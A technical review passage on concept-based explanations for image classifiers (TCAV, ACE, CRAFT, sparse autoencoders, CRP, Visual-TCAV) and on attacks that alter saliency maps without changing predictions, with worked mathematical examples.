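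The attacker needs access to the concept examples. This is a realistic danger for someone who downloads a public collection of textures, but much less so for someone who takes their own photographs. Saliency maps have a different weakness, in which the attacker alters the image being explained.

### The user has to suspect the right concept

TCAV can test only concepts for which somebody has collected examples. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, participants using TCAV rejected the flawed model only if the researchers had told them about possible spurious signals.

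Kim and colleagues also used TCAV to confirm some suspicions that other methods had raised. Stock and Cissé had already noticed that a network associated ping-pong balls with people of a particular race, and TCAV measured the association. An earlier visualisation had suggested the link between dumbbells and arms, because a network's picture of a dumbbell included an arm.

A user could instead test a long list of concepts and see which ones score highly, but would need to adjust the significance threshold for the length of the list to limit false positives. Kim and colleagues divide their threshold by two, which makes it 0.025 if they start from the usual 0.05. At that level, testing 1,000 irrelevant concepts would produce about 25 false positives.

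Long lists of concepts are also harder for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to pick out the concepts present in images. Participants recognised 71.7% of those concepts when the list had 8 and 56.8% when it had 32, and most preferred a limit of 32. With 8 concepts, participants who saw the explanations predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw examples instead. Results varied so much between people that the explanations offered little or no advantage.

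### Building concepts into the network

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid the search for a concept's direction. As Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, explain, such a network has to predict a fixed set of concepts from the image and then predict the class from those concepts alone:

$$x \longrightarrow c \longrightarrow y$$

Suppose the second step is linear and the "zebra" logit is $3 \times \text{stripes} + 1 \times \text{hooves}$. If the network gives a picture 0.9 for stripes and 0.8 for hooves, the logit is 2.7 + 0.8 = 3.5. The user can see that stripes contribute 2.7 of this without needing gradients or random pictures. A user who sees that the animal has no stripes can also set the stripes value to 0, which lowers the logit to 0.8. Doctors can correct a diagnosis in the same way, by changing the value for a sign that the network has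 misread.

The calculation is exact, but it is meaningful only if the value for "stripes" measures stripes. Margeloiu and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models can take shortcuts and ignore the intended concepts. Raman and colleagues found that some predict a concept from parts of the image far from the object. The low scores for bird concepts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' comparison also matter here, because researchers train bottleneck models on the same collection.

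The original design also requires people to label every concept across a large training set, and it can make the network less accurate because all the information has to pass through the concepts. Post-hoc versions reduce the loss of accuracy by adding the bottleneck to the features of an already trained network. Label-free versions reduce the labeling work by using a vision-language model to score how well each image matches the concepts in a written list.

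## Finding concepts automatically and locating them in an image

TCAV misses concepts that nobody has thought of, and its scores don't show where in an image a concept appears. If "striped" scores 0.9 for zebras, the network could be responding to stripes on the animals or on a fence behind them.

Researchers find concepts that nobody listed by extracting them from the network's activations. They then draw a saliency map for a single concept to show where it appears in an image.

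### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds concepts for TCAV to test. Kim was also on the team. ACE takes a trained classifier and some pictures of one class, and works as follows:

1. Cut each of 50 pictures into pieces three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. Large pieces can show objects, and small ones show textures.
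2. Enlarge each piece to the size the network accepts and record its activations at one layer.
3. Sort the pieces into 25 clusters with similar activations, and keep the 40 pieces closest to the centre of each.
4. Discard clusters whose pieces are too few or come from too few pictures.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its pieces as the concept examples.

The result is a ranked list of unnamed clusters. A person has to look at the pieces in each cluster and decide what they show, such as a police logo. In the Inception V3 network, tyres and the police logo ranked high for police vans. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Of 50 training pictures checked afterwards, 48 contained a jersey. With plain TCAV, a user would have had to think of jerseys before testing their importance.

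People find the clusters coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six images correctly 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what to call the clusters. When participants described a cluster in one word, on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which would imply different things about what the network uses.

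Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked concepts affect the network's predictions. On 1,000 images, removing the five most important concepts caused errors on more than 80% of the images that the network had classified correctly. They also pasted pieces from a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, so the pieces were often sufficient without the object's overall shape.

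ACE's filter for rare clusters can discard spurious features. ACE keeps a cluster only if its pieces come from more than a quarter of the pictures or number more than 100. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found was on about a fifth of the horse photographs, so about 10 of 50 pictures would have it. Cutting out the tags at three resolutions would give about 30 pieces, so ACE would probably have discarded them.

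ACE can also split one concept into several. It returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues don't know whether the network distinguishes them. The number of concepts depends partly on the settings. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 clusters by default and lets the user change the number of clusters and the sizes of the image pieces.

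### Splitting activations into parts

ACE assigns each piece to a single cluster, even if it shows both a saw blade and a tree trunk. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow a piece to contain several concepts in different amounts. They start from pictures that the network assigns to a class, whether rightly or wrongly, because they want to explain the network's mistakes too. They take random crops of these pictures and collect the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

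$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept's direction in the activations, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one crop contains. Suppose the layer has two neurons and the concepts are (1, 2) and (3, 0). A crop with activations (5, 4) then contains 2 units of the first concept and 1 of the second, because $2 \times (1, 2) + 1 \times (3, 0) = (5, 4)$. As with ACE, people name each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. If a concept makes no sense, they can take the 10% of crops with the most of it and factorise those crops' activations at an earlier layer.

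To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and records the network's output $Y$. A concept's score, its total Sobol index, is the share of the variance in $Y$ that remains on average when all the other multipliers are fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_j,\, j \neq i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

If $Y = M_1 M_2$, each concept has a Sobol score of 4/7. Sobol scores use variances, which can't cancel as the positive and negative derivatives in a TCAV score can, but they don't show direction. The scores are 0.8 and 0.2 for both $Y = 2M_1 - M_2$ and $Y = 2M_1 + M_2$, so a user can't tell from them whether the second concept counts for or against the class. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol score lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

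CRAFT can also map where each concept appears in an image, using any attribution method to trace the concept's amount back to the pixels. In one example, a ResNet-50 network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT attributed this to two concepts in different parts of the image, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants". People who shovel snow often wear ski pants, so this explanation is plausible, but editing the trousers or the ground and checking whether the prediction changes would be better evidence.

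Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with the user study that Colin and colleagues had designed, in which people learn to predict a classifier's output. The table shows accuracy in the last session.

| Training material | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and predictions only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| With ACE | 72.7% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| With CRAFT's concepts | 85.1% | 89.4% | 53.3% |
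| With CRAFT's concepts and maps | 95.5% | 85.5% | 49.4% |

For huskies and wolves, CRAFT beat Grad-CAM, which had reached 84.1%. For the leaves, it was about as good as the best saliency maps.

In the fox experiment, participants did no better with CRAFT than with examples alone, even though CRAFT aims to supply what saliency maps leave out. Unless CRAFT missed the right concepts, this result weakens the experiment as evidence that saliency maps fail because they show only which parts of an image influence the network.

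### Sparse autoencoders

Since 2025, much of the work on finding concepts in vision models has used sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. Here the input is the activations $h$ of a vision model, usually for one patch of an image, and the hidden layer $z$ contains the candidate concepts, called features:

$$z = \max\big(0,\, W_e(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + c$$

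Training minimises the error of the reconstruction $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the total size of the features:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes most features to zero for any given patch. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, for grass (1, 0), stripes (0, 1) and water (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the activations (0.6, 0.8) exactly with 0.6 of grass and 0.8 of stripes, at a penalty of 1.4λ, or with 1 of water, at a penalty of λ. Using water alone has the smaller penalty, so the autoencoder learns to use one feature instead of two. This lets it find more concepts than the layer has neurons.

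According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the hidden layer can be from 2 to over 100 times as wide as the layer it takes as input, and can have more than 100,000 features. That is too many to name by hand, so the usual solution is to collect the images or texts that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common.

*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are well suited to discovering unknown concepts, but so far the evidence from vision mostly concerns known ones. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders without labels on activations from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, then compared their features with objects that people had marked in the ADE20K photographs. On almost all measures, the sparse autoencoders matched these objects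 better than k-means clustering, which ACE uses, and a method related to CRAFT's factorisation. The paper describes this as validating a tool and claims no new scientific discoveries.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used a CLIP vision transformer to demonstrate a weakness in the naming step. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. But a transformer mixes information from the whole image, so a feature can be active on one patch because of something elsewhere. One feature, which Han and colleagues named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. They traced its activation back to the input and found that it depended on spilled pills and occurred only when the picture also contained a frowning face.

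One group of researchers inspected the first 100 features in each layer by eye, so their figures are approximate. Features that were active far from the evidence behind them were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. In an insertion test, a feature's activation recovered faster with the patches that the attribution method ranked highest than with the patches where the feature had been most active. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) extends this work and also finds such features.

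Finding out what a feature means can therefore require a saliency map for that feature instead of for the class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), adapted to transformers, worked best in these tests, ahead of integrated gradients and plain gradients.

### One map per channel

An ordinary LRP map adds up everything that reaches a pixel through all the channels of the network, where a channel is one of the grids of activations in a convolutional layer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate these contributions. Their method, CRP, runs the same backward pass but blocks every channel in a layer except the chosen ones:

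$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions over $i$. The factor $\delta_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, both with value 1. Channel A computes $3x_1 + x_2 = 4$, channel B computes $2x_2 = 2$, and the logit is their sum, 6. The ordinary LRP map is (3, 3), so the pixels appear to play the same role. The map for channel A is (3, 1) and the map for channel B is (0, 2), and these add up to the ordinary map.

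Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary map is brightest on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether their colour or their shape mattered, or how they compare with the feathers. CRP examines the prediction in more detail:

1. It ranks the channels of one layer by their relevance to this prediction.
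2. For each top channel, it searches a collection of images for those in which the channel was most relevant, and shows the parts that mattered. For channel 10 these parts were all red, and for channel 187 they were black or brown eyes.
3. The researchers look at these examples and name the channels. They called channel 10 "red spot", channel 187 "black eyes" and two others "dots".
4. CRP draws a separate map of the woodpecker for each channel. The red spot and the black eyes are on the head, and the dots are on the torso.
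5. It adds up the scores in each map to get the channel's contribution.

The dotted texture contributed most, even though the head was brightest on the ordinary map. A large dim area can outweigh a small bright one, as happened with the caption and the cab in Kim and colleagues' user study. The maps also showed that the "red spot" channel responded to a red stripe in the tail, which someone looking at the head would have missed.

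The examples in step 2 are images where the channel was most relevant to a prediction, not where it was most active. A channel can be active without affecting the result. Four channels in one network responded to buttons, but round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop".

The name someone gives a channel can still mislead. In a VGG-16 network, Achtibat and colleagues found channels that detected a watermark on a picture of a safe. Setting the 20 most relevant channels to zero showed that they had contributed to the prediction but hadn't determined it. One of them, channel 361, also helped the network recognise whistles and mops from similar watermarks, but it responded to a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs too. Someone who named it "watermark" and deleted it could make the network worse at recognising pumas.

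Achtibat and colleagues also ran a user study. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked people whether the border had affected the predictions. The table shows how often the participants were right.

| Explanation | When the border mattered | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP, with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
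| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP clearly did best, and integrated gradients were barely better than guessing. Yet participants who used integrated gradients were the most confident, and those who used CRP found its explanations the least clear. Participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP helps people find a problem nobody suspects.

### Locating and scoring a concept that the user chose

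Two other methods keep the user's own examples and CAVs but explain single pictures. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combined integrated gradients with TCAV. Their score multiplies the distance between a baseline $a'$ and the picture's activations $a$, measured along the CAV $v$, by the average slope in that direction:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha$$

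When a class's score has risen with stripes and then levelled off, TCAV's derivative is zero, but ICS still measures the stripes' contribution, as integrated gradients does for pixels. If the baseline is the same picture with some of the concept removed, $a' = a - \lambda v$, ICS equals the resulting drop in the network's output.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished vertical from horizontal bars with 100% accuracy on test images. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the answer. TCAV still found colour significant at two of three layers. ICS gave colour a score close to 0, and orientation a score of about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

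Averaging ICS over a class also gives a global score. For the basketball class in an EfficientNet network, TCAV gave the ball, jersey, floor and hoop the same score of 1, while ICS ranked the ball highest. ACE had ranked the jersey first, though in a different network. The explanations for these results also conflict. Schrouff and colleagues say many ImageNet basketball pictures show only the ball, which is hard to reconcile with a jersey appearing in 48 of 50 pictures.

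In their user study, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". They were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with global scores, and 82% with global scores and the ICS scores for each picture. The gain from the ICS scores is hard to interpret because participants saw the scores for the picture they were judging. These scores divide up the network's output for "zebra", so if they are all near zero, the network probably did not label the picture "zebra". Colin and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing the explanations during the test.

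ICS gives a number for each picture but no location. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add a map. They average the CAV over positions, which leaves one weight $p_i$ per channel, and use these weights to add up the channels' grids $F_i$:

$$M = \max\Big(0,\, \sum_i p_i F_i\Big)$$

They then rescale the map so that 1 corresponds to strong activation in the user's example pictures. The map is the same for every class because it shows where the network detects a concept, not whether the concept mattered to the prediction.

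Visual-TCAV uses a separate score to measure how much a concept contributes to a class's logit. Integrated gradients give each activation a share of the logit. Visual-TCAV multiplies this share by the channel's weight and by the map's value at that position, then adds up the results. For example, a share of 0.3 in a channel with weight 0.5, at a position where the map is 0.8, contributes 0.12. When a network labelled an ox "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit.

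De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV's scores on networks that they trained with different shares of tagged pictures. The tags were a "C" on cucumbers, a "T" on taxis and a "Z" on zebras. They used each network's accuracy on wrongly tagged pictures to estimate what it relied on. Visual-TCAV's scores followed this accuracy closely, while TCAV often gave high scores to both the tag and the object. The network whose training pictures all had tags had learned to label a picture "zebra" when it had neither a "C" nor a "T". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" a score of almost zero. But it keeps only positive contributions, so it can't show that the network relied on the absence of the other two tags.

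In a second test, GPT-5 was given explanations of 60 pictures for two of these networks and judged whether the tag or the object mattered more. It was right 98.33% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 71.67% with Grad-CAM and 65.83% with integrated gradients. The comparison favours Visual-TCAV, which gave GPT-5 a separate map and a numerical score for each concept, so it could pick the larger number. "Don't know" also counted as wrong, and made up 15% of the answers for Grad-CAM. A language model's judgement is also weak evidence of what people would understand.

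### How much the user controls

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders let the user choose only from the concepts they find. A doctor who wants to know whether a network uses hospital tags can look for a cluster that resembles them, but if there isn't one, she can't conclude that the network ignores tags. De Santis and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders often fail to extract a concept of interest even when it is important for the task. CRP lets her choose a channel, but there may not be one for the concept she has in mind. ICS and Visual-TCAV let her choose any concept for which she has examples but, like TCAV, they can't reveal concepts she hasn't considered.

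The two approaches work better together. A user could find jerseys with ACE, collect her own pictures of jerseys, and then measure their effect with ICS or by editing the photographs. She would still choose which concept to test, using the network's activations to find candidates.

### Tests of the concept maps themselves

A concept map can mark the wrong place or represent the wrong concept. De Santis and colleagues checked the location against the tags, whose positions they knew. The overlap between map and tag, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.43 for the "C" and 0.45 for the "T" across three layers. On pictures without the tag, the maps stayed almost completely dark. The maps therefore detect the tag reliably but outline it only roughly.

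They also removed the component of the activations along a concept's CAV. In three ImageNet networks, removing the highest-scoring concept lowered the logit most. This is good evidence that the direction affects the network's output, but not that it represents the concept it is labeled with, because the test uses the same CAV as the score.

The scores were stable when the examples changed. Using 30 example pictures instead of 120 for "striped", or instead of 75 for "steeple", changed the average score by less than 0.01. Mixing 30 random pictures into 30 real examples raised the average score slightly. However, these were harmless changes to the examples, not small changes to the picture being explained.

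The main experiments on CRAFT, CRP and ICS don't include an attack on the image being explained either. There is no obvious reason why their maps should be less vulnerable than ordinary saliency maps. CRP uses the same backward pass as LRP, and CRAFT draws its maps with existing attribution methods. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) argues that a concept-based explanation isn't reliable merely because people can understand it. It proposes changing selected regions of the input and checking whether the concept scores change when those regions are relevant and stay steady otherwise.

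Related methods have already failed tests of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks on concept bottleneck models that erase a concept, introduce one, or both, without changing the predicted label. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that, in language models, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the concepts active before and after the replacement by roughly 30%. Its deliberate attacks changed the concepts but left the language model's own activations largely intact, so the weakness seems to lie in the autoencoder rather than in the model it explains.

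## How small input changes alter the map but not the prediction

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI 2019) describes attribution attacks, which make small changes to an input that alter its saliency map but not the model's prediction. Kim and colleagues cited the paper when they wrote that saliency maps may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

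### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker starts with an image $x$, a trained network whose weights stay fixed, and a saliency method that produces the map $I(x)$. The aim is to find the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

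$D$ measures how much the two maps differ. The first condition lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an $\epsilon$ of 8 allows changes of about 3% of the range. The second condition keeps the label the same but would still allow the network's confidence to fall, for example from 95% to 40%. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their attacks didn't significantly change the confidence either.

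They first divided each map by its total, so that the scores add up to 1 and the attacker gains nothing by making the whole map brighter. They then tried three versions of $D$, each with a different aim:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker picks.

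The centre of mass is the average position of the pixels, weighted by their scores. For a row of four pixels with scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the centre of mass is at $0.7 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.6$. If the attack reverses the order of the scores, the centre of mass moves to 3.4.

The search for $\delta$ takes 300 small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase $D$, moves the pixel by 0.5 in that direction, and undoes any change beyond $\epsilon$. The attacker then keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those that still have the original label.

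This calculation requires second derivatives, because the plain gradient map already consists of first derivatives. Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, whose graph is two straight lines, so the second derivatives of their logits are zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search. The images they found also worked against the original ReLU network.

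### Results on 512 photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They computed the saliency maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each activation with its value for a reference input.

For comparison, a random change of 8 to each pixel, up or down, left on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were far more effective than this random noise, and did about equally well on this measure. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

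The result for random noise is less bad than it sounds. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, so an overlap of, say, 25% is far above chance. The overlap can also be low when a map looks much the same. Suppose a map highlights a dog's head, which covers 5,000 pixels with nearly equal scores. A little noise could completely reshuffle their order, so that only about 200 of the top 1,000 stayed there. The overlap would be 20%, but the map would still highlight the head.

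Ghorbani and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Random noise changed small patches of high scores but didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change better than top-k overlap did, and the mass-centre attack changed the maps' appearance most. Top-k overlap therefore matters to someone who relies on individual pixels, but it doesn't reliably show whether a person looking at the heatmap would draw a different conclusion.

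A targeted attack can move a saliency map's focus to a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, changes of at most 8 per pixel moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck". Ghorbani and colleagues give only examples of this attack and don't report how often it succeeds, because someone has to choose the region for each image. They worry about a doctor who uses a map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If someone has tampered with the image, the diagnosis may be correct while the map highlights the wrong place.

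Influence functions, which estimate which training images affected a prediction most, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack as saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked them on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, again with changes of at most 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case, the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential images were now pink and red roses.

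### Making a map match a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set themselves a harder task. Instead of just disrupting a map, they tried to make it match a target map $h^t$ of their choice. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

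where $h$ is the map and $g$ is the network's output for all classes. The first term brings the map closer to the target, and the second penalises any change in the output. This is stricter than keeping the label the same, because it also discourages changes in the network's confidence and in the runner-up classes. The formula sets no limit on how much the image may change. Dombrowski and colleagues started the search from the original image and checked afterwards that the altered one was still very similar.

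"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" (Dombrowski et al., 2019) opens with an altered image whose map shows the words "this explanation was manipulated". The main experiment used a VGG-16 network and 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each of six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. The researchers altered each image to make its map match that of another randomly selected image. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its map looked like that of a cat.

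The maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

This is strong evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one method or network. Sarpong and Commey now say it is well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. But both experiments give the attacker full access to the network, and neither includes Grad-CAM.

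### Two pixels and a maximum

A function of two pixels shows how a map can change while the output stays the same. Let the logit be the larger of the two pixel values, $g = \max(x_1, x_2)$.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (1.00, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.00) |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

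Each pixel changes by 0.01, which nobody would notice. The logit doesn't change, but all the credit in the maps moves from the first pixel to the second because the gradient depends only on which pixel is larger, not on how much larger it is.

Integrated gradients fails here because the first pixel is larger along the whole path from black to (1.00, 0.99), and the second is larger along the whole path to (0.99, 1.00). With a baseline of (0, 0.5) instead of black, the second pixel is larger for the first 98% of the path to (1.00, 0.99) and for all of the path to (0.99, 1.00). The scores are then about (0.02, 0.48) before the change and (0, 0.50) after it. Averaging over a path can therefore keep a map stable if the change leaves most of the path on the same side of the switch. This may be why Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients harder to attack, though they didn't test this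 explanation.

Each of the many units in a ReLU network acts as a switch that is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the logit is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient stays the same. The gradient can jump when a unit switches, and a small change to a photograph can switch many units at once.

### The Hessian

For a smooth network, the second derivatives determine how quickly the gradient map changes. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives, with one row and one column per pixel:

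$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}, \qquad \nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For example, let $S = x_1 + x_2 + 25(x_1 - x_2)^2$. At (0.5, 0.5), the logit is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so both pixels matter equally. The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & -50 \\ -50 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a change of $\delta = (0.01, -0.01)$, $H\delta$ is (1, −1) and the gradient becomes (2, 0). The second pixel's saliency is now zero, but the logit has risen only from 1 to 1.01. The small input change greatly alters the map because the entries of the Hessian are large compared with the gradient.

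A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so changing the input cannot alter its gradient map. Its gradient-times-input map does change, but each pixel's score changes only in proportion to the pixel's value. If a pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.53, its score changes by 6%. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that an attack on a map needs some non-linearity in the model.

In the example with the maximum, the Hessian is zero at both points, so it doesn't describe the change, which happens entirely at the switch between them. Replacing ReLU with softplus turns each switch into a short, sharp bend, where the second derivatives are large but finite. The attacker can then use these derivatives to find the bends.

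### Why large images are easier to attack

Large images are easier to attack because many tiny changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues show this with a model that applies a curved function $q$ to a single weighted sum of the pixels, $S = q(w \cdot x)$. If the attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum changes by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When the weight vector has a fixed length, that sum of absolute values grows with the number of pixels.

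However, their model doesn't quite show that small input changes alter the map. Its gradient is $q'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so changing the input scales every pixel's score by the same factor. That factor cancels when the map is divided by its total, as in their experiments.

The argument works with two weighted sums. Let $a$ be a weighted sum of the pixels in the left half of an image and $b$ a weighted sum of those in the right half, and let the logit be the larger of the two. The gradient map highlights only the half with the larger sum. Suppose $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. Suppose also that the weights for each half are equal in size, some positive and some negative, and form a vector of length 1.

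To move the map to the other half, the attacker has to raise $b$ by slightly more than 1. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, each half has 25,088 pixels, and the sizes of its weights add up to $\sqrt{25{,}088} \approx 158$. The attacker therefore has to change each pixel in that half by slightly more than $1/158$, or about 0.6% of its range. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the weights add up to only about 23, so each pixel has to change by about 4.4%. In both cases the logit stays at about 5, because $a$ hasn't changed and $b$ is now only slightly larger.

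The same calculation shows why a deliberate attack works much better than random noise. If each pixel in the larger image changes by 0.6% in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and $b$ typically changes by only about 0.006.

In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, the 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 were more robust than ImageNet photographs. This agrees with the argument, but the CIFAR-10 experiment also used a different network and the top 100 pixels instead of the top 1,000, so image size may not be the only reason.

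A high number of dimensions also helps an attacker change the map without changing the prediction. In the model with one weighted sum, the direction that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the logit most, so an attack on the map would disturb the prediction. In deeper networks, the two directions can differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the fragility of an explanation can be orthogonal to that of the prediction. An attacker can then push the image in a direction that changes the map a lot and the logit very little.

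### Following the surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how the map can change while the prediction stays the same. All the images that give a class the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. An attacker can move an image along the surface without changing its score, and the gradient changes direction as the surface bends.

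The contour of $\max(x_1, x_2) = 1$ runs up the line $x_1 = 1$ to a square corner at (1, 1), then turns left along the line $x_2 = 1$. The two images in the example lie on either side of the corner, each 0.01 away from it. The gradient is (1, 0) on the first line and (0, 1) on the second.

The curvature of a surface measures how sharply it bends. For a circle it is one divided by the radius, and at a square corner it is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with softplus units,

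$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images with the same score. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and $d$ is the length of the shortest route between the images along the surface. The map can change by at most this curvature times this distance.

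We can check this on the example by rounding off the corner with a quarter circle of radius 0.01 that joins the same two images. The curvature is 100 and the route is 0.0157 long, so the gradient can change by at most 1.57. It turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which is close to that bound. If the radius were 1 instead, the gradient could change by at most 0.0157 over a route of the same length.

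The theorem also explains how two nearly identical images can have very different maps even if the surface bends only moderately. If the surface is folded, the path along it from one image to the other can be much longer than the straight line between them, and the gradient can keep changing direction along that whole path.

Because the bound is only an upper limit, it guarantees a stable map when the curvature is low but doesn't prove that high curvature makes a map unstable. It also covers only the gradient method. Dombrowski and colleagues leave LRP and similar methods to future work, although their experiments suggest that something similar holds for those methods. A ReLU network's surface has corners, so the bound places no limit on how much the map can change. With softplus, the limit depends on how gently the units bend, which is why the paper also proposes smoothing as a defence.

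### Attacks without access to the network

The attacks described so far use the network's weights to calculate which way to change each pixel. Someone tampering with images for a hospital's diagnostic software would usually not have those weights. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) showed that an attacker can alter the map using only the network's output and the map itself, which some software displays anyway.

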